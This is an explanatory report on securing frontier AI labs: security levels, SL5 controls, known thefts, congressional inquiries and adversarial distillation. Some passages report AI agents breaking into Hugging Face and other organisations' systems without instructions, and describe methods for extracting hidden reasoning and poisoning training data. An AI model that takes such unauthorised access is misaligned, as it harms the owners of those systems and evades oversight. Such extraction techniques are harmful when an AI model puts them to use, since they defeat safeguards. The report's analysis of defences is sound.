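A lab can confine a frontier model's terabytes of weights to a few servers and watch for large transfers, but an algorithmic secret may be only a few lines of code, and many employees may know it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, extended the earlier scale to such secrets. It drew on 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half of whom contributed remotely.

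They identified 44 ways to steal a lab's secrets, most of which also apply to model weights. The six new ones include coaxing information out of staff in conversation, risks from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. An overheard conversation may give away an entire secret, whereas it can at best help a thief reach the file containing the weights. The experts worried most about people, including employees who let something slip at a conference or a party. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former staff.

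How hard a secret is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A lab can't hide for long that its model reasons step by step before answering, but it may be able to hide a subtle training trick for years. Even the most valuable secrets can be hard to guard. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is so compact that it could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

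The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. ISL1 adds little to the basic protections for weights. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 makes this official, with named compartments, lists of authorised staff and monitoring of what passes between compartments. At ISL4, encryption and the computers' operating systems enforce the divisions, so that even a spy on the staff could reach only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.

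The lower levels cost little, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have many of the measures in place. ISL3 noticeably restricts how people work. ISL4 adds strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report personal relationships, and checks on staff leaving secure areas. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected secrets and may require researchers to live on site. Such rules hinder AI research more than most work because progress often comes from combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed that protection against states required strong, expensive measures, but disagreed about whether it was worth the price. Those with an intelligence background mostly considered advanced physical measures essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

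In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) argued that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would reduce AI labs' productivity too much. She has no reason to play down the need for protection, since she co-leads a task force of about 40 people that is trying to make SL5 available to American labs.

A rough calculation suggests how much slower research a lab might accept in exchange for security. Like Aschenbrenner, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. If dividing up its staff slowed a lab's progress by 10%, its methods would be about 2.7 times as efficient after a year instead of three times. If the division stopped a rival that had been stealing everything, the rival would lose the full threefold gain. Judged only by the lab's lead over that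 rival, the division would be worthwhile if it withheld more than about a tenth of the year's progress, not counting what the rival would have discovered anyway. ISL3 should easily meet that threshold, but the stricter levels might slow research by much more than 10%. The lab would also fall behind any domestic competitor that let its staff talk freely, which is the collective problem Aschenbrenner described.

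### Where the labs stand

In the same talk, on 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no public source stated it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also places most labs at SL2 to SL3. The field is small and both estimates may rest on the same informal knowledge, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

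If they are right, a typical lab could fend off a freelance hacker and had some protection against criminals and its own staff. It had no reliable defence against an intelligence agency's routine operations, let alone its priority ones. Algorithmic secrets were probably even less safe, since protecting them takes measures beyond those needed for weights.

Thiergart's estimate is now a year and a half old. Labs have presumably improved their security since then, but attackers have improved too, so a lab that had changed nothing since May 2025 would now be less secure. RAND measures attackers by their people and money, and capable AI lets a small group do work that used to need a larger one. Thiergart mentioned that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Fourteen months after her talk, hundreds of OpenAI's agents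 broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so.

Companies' own publications help only a little in assessing their security. Many companies now have policies for securing their models, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*. In 2024, RAND observed that such policies often named the attackers a model should withstand but did not yet contain concrete plans for stopping them. A company's decisions can reveal more. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November partly to protect its weights better, which suggests that its managers considered its existing protection inadequate for the next model.

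The flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's systems after the Hugging Face breach are also relevant to theft. They were investigating runaway agents rather than espionage, and did not assign OpenAI a security level, but a spy inside the network could have exploited the same gap in monitoring. Thiergart argues that labs should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat. The review is also a reason to discount any security level that a lab claims for itself.

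### The known cases

In the best-documented theft from an American AI developer, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the indictment described in The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. Within weeks of the first upload, Ding had an offer to become chief technology officer of a Beijing company. He later founded his own AI start-up in China. He didn't tell Google about the offer or the start-up, and during his long trips to China a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as though he was at work.

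Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023. Ding told the company that he had saved the files only as evidence of his work. He resigned a week later, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of trade secret theft, then expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. He pleaded not guilty. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race Runs Through Your Company's Chat* reported that a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on multiple counts in early 2026, the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

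Ding took technical secrets that would help a company build the infrastructure for training models, not model weights, so the case shows more about the protection of such secrets than about the protection of weights. SL3 and ISL3 should stop an attacker like him, a single insider whose methods didn't rely on a state's resources. Thiergart says most people regard Google as a leader in security, yet about a year and a half passed between Ding's first upload and the company's discovery of the theft.

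The public learned of an intrusion at OpenAI more than a year after it happened. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had gotten into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The messages could still have been useful to a competitor, since staff discussions can contain algorithmic secrets.

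Weights have leaked too. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time got out and could not be recovered. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in early 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both leaks became known because the weights were public, but a state that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep them private.

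### What a lack of known cases can show

The public knows of few cases of hostile actors stealing model weights, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story from the autumn of 2026. Some advocates nevertheless say theft is already happening. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* lists "directly stealing American AI technology" among the methods that China's government and companies already use. That phrase could cover Ding's files as well as weights, and the institute lists distillation separately. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused leading Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". OODA Loop's *U.S. Agencies Say Top Chinese AI Companies Systematically Copied American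 Models* noted that the agencies did not claim Chinese intelligence was involved.

Other warnings are about what China could do. At a House hearing in April, a witness said the United States could not safeguard its model weights if China decided to steal them (Select Committee Democrats, 2026). In written testimony for that hearing, Mahmood distinguished the methods China uses now from those it might use in future. China has a clear motive, since stealing weights, algorithms or know-how would strengthen its industry and undercut American companies in their markets, as Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission. Chinese hackers also have the means. The Cipher Brief points out that they have already breached Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies.

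Having the motive and means to steal a frontier model does not prove that a state has done so, but the absence of a known theft is not strong evidence that none has occurred. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a successful theft would become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. If such a theft would become public 80% of the time, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 17%. If it would become public only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

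For the most capable states, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Those officials work for agencies that benefit from a sense of threat, and outsiders cannot check their count, but the known cases also involved long delays. Google took about a year and a half to detect Ding, and the public learned of the intrusion at OpenAI more than a year after it happened. A theft carried out in 2026 might not surface until 2028, so the clean record is better evidence about security in 2023 than about the security of the models labs are guarding now.

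Criminals who sold a frontier model, or activists who published one, would probably reveal the theft by doing so, as happened with the Meta leak. Such cases are scarce, which suggests either that labs are coping reasonably well with these attackers or that few have tried. The scarcity does not help establish whether a foreign intelligence service already has a copy.

### Congress asks the companies

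The companies know more about their security than the public does, and members of both parties in Congress have started to ask them about it. In April 2026, a group of senators sent nine firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, nine questions to answer by 20 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that they asked how each firm vets and monitors staff with privileged access, and how many Chinese nationals can reach its weights. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), the senators also asked whether the firms could prevent Chinese agents from stealing their models and had a policy of notifying the government about threats.

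Nationality is a crude measure of insider risk. Thiergart says that foreign citizens make up an extremely high share of labs' technical staff and may hold critical, irreplaceable positions. The number of people who can copy the weights, whatever their nationality, would be a better measure of a lab's exposure. Some of RAND's experts insisted that this number must fall to the low tens, while others considered so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

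Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for details of how they defend against such attempts. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that a hostile group outside any government's control could use stolen weights to endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, Alper reported for Reuters.

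Khanna's warning about the lead is somewhat overstated, since stolen weights go out of date and a thief would need enough chips to run them on a large scale. But he is right that national security now depends on the cybersecurity of a few companies. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, made a similar point to Defense One (2026), saying the United States should rethink counterintelligence because control no longer rests with the government alone.

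Khanna could only ask because he was in the minority, but Democrats take control of the House in January, and a committee chair has more ways to insist on an answer. Counts of attempted thefts would be easy to misread, because a lab with poor monitoring would miss many attempts and might report fewer than a lab with good monitoring. To interpret the counts, Congress would also need to know how each company looks for intruders, how long past intruders went unnoticed, and whether an outside team has tested the company's security by trying to take the weights.

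## Raising lab security to withstand a foreign state

Congress may get fuller answers next year. But a company that knows exactly how exposed its models are can still decide not to protect them better, because it pays the whole cost of extra security and suffers only part of the loss if a foreign state steals a model.

### Why a company may protect too little

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a foreign state will steal a lab's best model. The theft would cost the company $5 billion and the country $30 billion, a figure that includes the company's own loss. Security good enough to prevent it costs $1 billion a year. The company can expect to save only 10% of $5 billion, or $0.5 billion a year, so it doesn't buy the security. The country can expect to save $3 billion a year, which is $2 billion more than the security costs.

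These figures are invented, and others would give a different answer. The company would pay for the security itself if the yearly chance of theft were above 20%, or if a theft would cost it more than $10 billion. If a theft would cost the whole country less than $10 billion, declining to pay would be the right decision for everyone. With the original figures, imperfect security would still benefit the country as long as it stopped more than a third of thefts.

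In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Sella Nevo writes that a foreign state could plant a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war without hurting the company's peacetime profits. Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights.

Competition makes the problem worse. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. A rival with the same budget that skipped SL5 would have 50% more to spend on everything else. Ladish thought some companies might reach SL4 unprompted to protect their valuable intellectual property, but not SL5.

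In the invented example, a government could change the company's decision by paying a little over half of the $1 billion. It could also fine companies whose models are stolen. If every theft were discovered, the fine would have to be at least $5 billion. If only one in ten were, it would have to be $50 billion, which few companies could pay. Since states usually steal in secret, subsidising or requiring precautions makes more sense than punishing losses.

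### What the highest level requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) of the SL5 Task Force, is the most detailed public account of SL5. The task force's technical side has grown to about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs. The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which are individual safeguards such as requiring two people to approve an action. It keeps the catalogue's wording and adds instructions for AI labs to 43 controls in ten families.

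| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | A physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Tamper protection for AI chips |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features written into chip contracts |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that run only code with an approved digital signature |
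| Access control | 4 | Two people to approve operations on weights |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Entrances with two interlocking doors |
| Personnel security | 3 | Deeper background checks for more sensitive jobs |
| Configuration management | 1 | No unapproved software near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity before exchanging data |
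| Program management | 1 | A team that looks for insider threats |

A lab with these controls would have its own network, with no connection to the internet. The computers that work directly with the most sensitive models would sit in "weight enclaves", which are even more isolated parts of that network. Researchers and AI systems could run experiments elsewhere on the network, but code would have to be tested and digitally signed before entering an enclave. The whole network would be in windowless, shielded rooms that follow the rules for American intelligence facilities.

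A lab would need many more controls than these 43 to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues chose the ones that take years to prepare. Chips are the clearest case, because manufacturers must build in security features before they finalise a design. A lab that asks for them later must wait for another generation of chips. Shielding is also hard to add to an existing building, and a lab needs time to vet staff and find trustworthy suppliers. Fourteen of the 43 controls concern what a lab buys and from whom.

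The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It is mainly concerned about a lab close to fully automating AI research. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei's remark in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from building its own successor. If Amodei is right, SL5 could come too late even if the project meets its target. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that automated AI research will likely arrive before SL5 unless labs or governments change course.

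### What three of the controls stop and cost

Control SC-7(10) limits how fast data can leave an enclave. This works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. If the hardware let out only one megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months, even if nobody noticed. That limit would still let out about 20,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a research team but not for a service with millions of customers.

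The limit would make it hard to train one model across several data centres, because the centres exchange huge amounts of data during training. Labs would have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may rule out such training. The limit also does little to protect algorithmic secrets, since a few lines of code are small enough to send out almost instantly.

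A bribed employee or a spy on the staff might bypass the network and go straight to the machines. Under control PE-2(3), only people with the highest internal clearance may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present. Everyone else, including suppliers' repair staff, needs an escort, and the lab logs what they do. This makes it much harder for one person to steal a drive or tamper with a chip, though two people could still conspire. A room staffed around the clock would need at least nine full-time employees with that clearance, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. The lab would have to reassign some of its most trusted staff or hire and vet new people.

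Control SC-49 is designed for the case where an intruder has already taken over the computer to which an AI chip is attached. That computer now has considerable power over the chip, but under SC-49 it could not override the chip's own block on access to the part of its memory that holds the weights. Labs cannot yet buy everything they need for this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and chip makers' security plans don't cover physical attacks. SC-49 would therefore require years of work with chip makers, who would have to decide that labs want the feature enough to justify redesigning their products.

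Other parts of SL5 need scientific progress as well as money. An attacker can hide material in training data that makes a model misbehave later. The draft requires labs to quarantine and screen outside data, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They also don't know whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between sites, or whether private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help.

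### What a government can contribute

The draft is voluntary. The task force plans to work with NIST and the labs on industry standards, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. A binding standard would remove the competitive disadvantage of good security. But the draft leaves important details open, including the speed limit for data leaving an enclave and the amount of shielding, so a legislature that turned it into law now would be making guesses binding. The legislature could instead require each lab to start on the measures that take longest and to show by a set date that it can withstand a test attack, and let the lab choose its methods.

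Defence contractors already face rules of this kind. Organisations that handle classified information must run insider threat programmes, and cloud providers that work with secret Defense Department data must meet the IL6 standard, which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the starting point for SL5. Contractors can also use encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency and a government programme of trusted chip suppliers. Both the duties and the help depend on working for the government, and even a lab that does so could keep Pentagon data in a sealed room and its own best model on an ordinary company network without breaking these rules.

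The United States spent more than $50 billion on intellectual property for the F-35 fighter, according to Ladish, but China stole many of the plans. Its hackers broke into less secure contractors on the project and used that access to reach others. A security standard for labs would therefore have to cover their suppliers too, and the SL5 draft requires labs to pass its requirements on to subcontractors.

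Public money could speed up work that no single lab has enough reason to fund. Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national programme led by the White House. The NSA would help companies examine their software for weaknesses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure code automatically. The government would also share some of its anti-tampering technology with chip designers and map the supply chain down to individual components. All labs could use the results, so none would fall behind by paying for them. Critics could fairly ask why taxpayers should protect some of the world's most valuable companies. The best answer is that the public may bear most of the loss from a theft, as in the invented example, and that the government could ask the companies to share the cost.

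The state also has vetting powers that companies lack. Labs can ask applicants to fill in a private version of the SF-86, the form American officials complete for a security clearance, but they can check the answers only against sources legally open to them. Employment laws also restrict what labs may ask. Nevo suggests that federal agencies develop a screening process for AI staff, with changes to employment law if necessary, and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. He also wants intelligence agencies to warn labs about plots against them, and to speed up clearances for key employees so that they can receive those warnings.

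The state would also have to protect the vetting files. Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers stole 22 million US government personnel records, including answers from clearance forms about debts, relationships and foreign contacts. A foreign state that stole similar files on AI researchers could use them to choose whom to blackmail.

Attack tests may be the government contribution that is hardest to replace. A foreign state can plant a spy in a lab or sabotage another company's software to get in, but a commercial testing firm cannot legally do either. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack the most important AI systems every three months, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Labs would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. The agencies may be reluctant, because unknown software flaws can cost millions of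 dollars to find and become useless once someone repairs them. A government that wanted realistic tests would have to order its agencies to use up some of their best attack methods.

The most drastic option is for the government to take custody of the models. Nevo proposes highly secure data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars. He would begin with a feasibility study and small prototypes that could run models but not pretrain them. The prototypes could also house a model in an emergency, if a lab discovered after training that the model was too dangerous to keep on site.

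Ladish adds that fewer sites would give attackers fewer ways in. But the government is not obviously a better guardian than the labs. Hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI, and many of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies, which pay more. The state is better than the labs at attacking computer systems, vetting people and guarding buildings. It would make sense for the government to start with tests, vetting and public research, and to build a small secure site for emergencies. Permanent government custody of the most capable models would be justified only if the tests showed that labs could not protect them even with that help.

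### What the labs have done themselves

In an early post, *frontier model security*, Anthropic argued that labs should protect frontier models far better than companies usually protect commercial technology, and it recommended government rules to encourage this. Its security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, according to Ladish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists protection of model weights as common to the published policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

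Some of the policies set low security targets. When Nevo wrote his proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, described improvements to the company's containment and monitoring after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Containment that keeps a model from escaping can also make its weights harder to steal. In November, around the time it delayed its next training run, Anthropic reported that it had set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. Both claims should be treated as unaudited until an outside evaluator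 publicly confirms them. Even then, the number of fixes would be hard to interpret, because it could reflect a thorough search or very insecure systems, and it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

Outside firms could check a sample of the 18,000 repairs without access to any weights. Anthropic has already used a similar check in a separate project, in which its Mythos model looked for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source programs and rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company and six independent security firms assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90%.

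### Objections to tighter security

Critics of SL5 worry most that it would slow research. Nevo replies that the government should develop the tools now but not make labs use them until a model becomes important enough to need them. That would postpone most of the slowdown. But if SL5 takes six months to switch on, a lab that waits until it discovers a dangerous ability leaves the model exposed for those six months. Nevo's reply is a good argument for preparing early, but research would still slow down once the measures were in force.

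Thiergart and colleagues apply the strictest rules only inside the enclaves to limit the disruption. AI systems can test their ideas on the rest of the network without waiting for full human review of every program. People who study a model's internal workings would be disrupted more, because they need direct access to the weights and could no longer write and run code inside the enclaves as they went along. Some of that work is safety research, so a lab would need to give it enough engineers and computing power to offset the delay.

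The US government generally gives security clearances only to citizens, so if every researcher needed one, American labs could lose some of their best people, perhaps to foreign competitors. The SL5 draft instead sorts jobs into five levels according to what each job gives access to. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions even after they leave. A lab could reserve government clearances for the few people who handle the weights and let most foreign researchers work elsewhere on the network, though this would still close some senior jobs to them. The task force has not settled how to vet foreigners as thoroughly as Americans, or how much monitoring is practical under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois.

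Secrecy can also shut out people who might notice that a lab is being reckless. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access, like that of employees, that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide. Tighter security would give a lab another excuse to refuse. But evaluators rarely need to take anything sensitive away. They could pass the same vetting as employees, work inside the protected rooms and leave with only their written findings. The greater danger is that the company or the government would suppress those findings. A law could guarantee evaluators access and the right to report to Congress, and allow officials to remove technical details from their reports but not conclusions.

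The objection about government power is the hardest to answer. Ladish favours heavy government involvement in security but is also quite worried about a government having exclusive control of such a powerful technology. A state that guarded the only copies of the best models could use them for surveillance or against its opponents, and secrecy would make such abuse hard to detect.

The government could have custody of a model without controlling how it is used. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve operations on the weights, and it suggests splitting the encryption keys so that neither can act alone. If the company held one part of the key and the government another, neither could secretly copy or move the model. The two could still collude, and a determined government could threaten the company until it gave in. Courts and legislators would still have to watch how officials used their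 access.

### How to tell when a lab is secure enough

An official should want an outside body to inspect the lab's protected rooms, trace every copy of the weights and test a sample of chips to check that the security features work. A completed checklist would not be enough, especially if the lab had filled it in. In the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief or site manager approves the protected rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

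Test attacks provide stronger evidence, but it takes years of them to show that a lab is secure. Suppose a lab has a one-in-five chance of losing its weights whenever a state makes a serious attempt. It would still have a 41% chance of surviving four quarterly tests. To be 95% confident that the chance of losing the weights was below 5% per attempt, the government would need to see 59 successful defences in a row, which would take nearly 15 years at that pace.

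Testers can learn more from each exercise by attacking the layers of defence separately. In one test they might start with an employee's password, and in another with control of a computer inside the enclave. The official can then see whether the inner defences would protect the weights if the outer ones failed. Testers should also record how long the lab took to notice them, because a lab that keeps its weights without detecting the attack may have been lucky.

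For a lab that has prepared SL5 but not switched it on, the official should also order a rehearsal. The lab would move a real model into the protected network and continue useful research there, and the official would time the move. If it took a year instead of the promised six months, the lab would have to start six months earlier when it expected a dangerous model. Any approval should expire when the lab trains a much more capable model or moves its weights to a new site, since either change can make old test results irrelevant.

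## Stopping rivals from copying models through ordinary access

Even if a lab passes every security test, a rival could copy much of what makes its model valuable by training another model on the answers the lab sells. This is called distillation, and labs routinely do it to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is about adversarial distillation, where someone else distills a model without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that this can copy a model's core abilities without its safety measures.

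### From a paid answer to a trained model

A rival picks a skill it wants to copy, such as fixing software bugs, and writes thousands of prompts that require it. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) through the same app or API that other customers use, and saves the replies. It discards bad examples, such as code that fails when run, and trains its own model (the student) on the rest.

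This training works like pretraining, except that the student predicts the words in the teacher's replies. The penalty for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher actually used. A probability of 10% gives a penalty of about 2.3, and 50% gives about 0.7. Reducing the total penalty makes the student answer more like the teacher.

A rival can also use the model it is copying to grade answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude do this with a scoring guide. A lab can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so its own model learns from practice as well as from imitating the other model's answers.

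Rivals can copy a model without breaking in, but they often use deceit to get enough access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Chinese labs go through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Proxies also use stolen credit cards and real customers' stolen credentials, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

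### What a student learns well and badly

Code and sequences of actions are easy to copy because the lab can't hide them. When a developer uses Claude to edit files or run tests, most of that work happens on the developer's own machine, so the model's commands have to appear there. ChinaTalk points out that a rival can run the code to check that it works, train on the successful examples and add its own reinforcement learning without seeing the model's reasoning.

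A rival learns much less from the final answer when it is a single number, as in many mathematical problems. There the valuable part is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, which labs now mostly hide. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment that tested how much this reasoning adds, using student models that all started from the same pretrained model. Some students learned from what users normally see, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the original model's use of tools. Others also learned from the original model's exact reasoning, and they generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Hiding the reasoning should therefore make copies worse, but a rival can still learn from what users see.

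A distilled model doesn't inherit the safeguards of the model it was copied from. Anthropic also found that a distilled model could help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful in both. A lab therefore can't solve the problem by blocking only dangerous topics.

A rival that has collected Claude's answers still needs a good base model and enough chips to train it on them. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that export controls therefore limit it. The company has long supported those controls, but the argument is sound within limits.

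### What the labs say happened

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax mainly targeted Claude's ability to code and use software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

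The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July and published figures for four other firms. The periods differ greatly in length, so the table adds a rough daily average.

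| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to help train its Qwen models. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Fable model as $50 per million tokens (the word fragments in which labs measure text). At that price, 151 million answers would have cost only about $15 million if each ran to 2,000 tokens.

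Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly went further and forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. One of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and had submitted surveillance footage. Another exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, Chinese labs were sending sensitive state data to an American company, which would give Beijing its own reason to stop them.

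OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. In September, OpenAI described a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators sent 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, though not all of the requests succeeded. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI put people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign but wasn't sure that one group was behind all of it.

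Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. In September, China's Commerce Ministry said the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a normal industry technique and accused the United States of double standards, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October.

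All the figures come from the accusers, who compete with the accused and want the US government's help against them. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It says some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is specific enough to be credible, but outsiders would need Anthropic's logs to check it. The FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms in September, which strengthens the case, though the agencies may have relied partly on the accusers' evidence.

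Even accurate counts would not show how much the student models learned. Alibaba also used Claude to build its research infrastructure, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Part of the growth since February may also be due to better detection.

### Hiding the reasoning and spotting the copier

Labs look for patterns across accounts, because a single distillation request can seem harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which looks ordinary unless hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. The company tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. It can also demand proof of identity when an account appears to resell Claude or operate from a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

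The other main defence is to withhold the model's reasoning. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the original and restricts how customers can move it between accounts and conversations. A separate filter is meant to block requests designed to extract the original.

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the figure refers to hidden reasoning, so it doesn't mean that rivals are collecting 90% less code. It also depends on what Anthropic can detect, so it would fall by the same amount whether a distiller gave up or moved to a channel the company couldn't see.

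OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. This was an internal test, so the results depend on how good OpenAI's simulated attackers were.

Independent researchers found in early July that they could recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reported the weakness, and after the companies acknowledged it, the same attacks no longer worked. This confirms only that the companies closed one route, which is less than either company's figures suggest.

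### What still gets through

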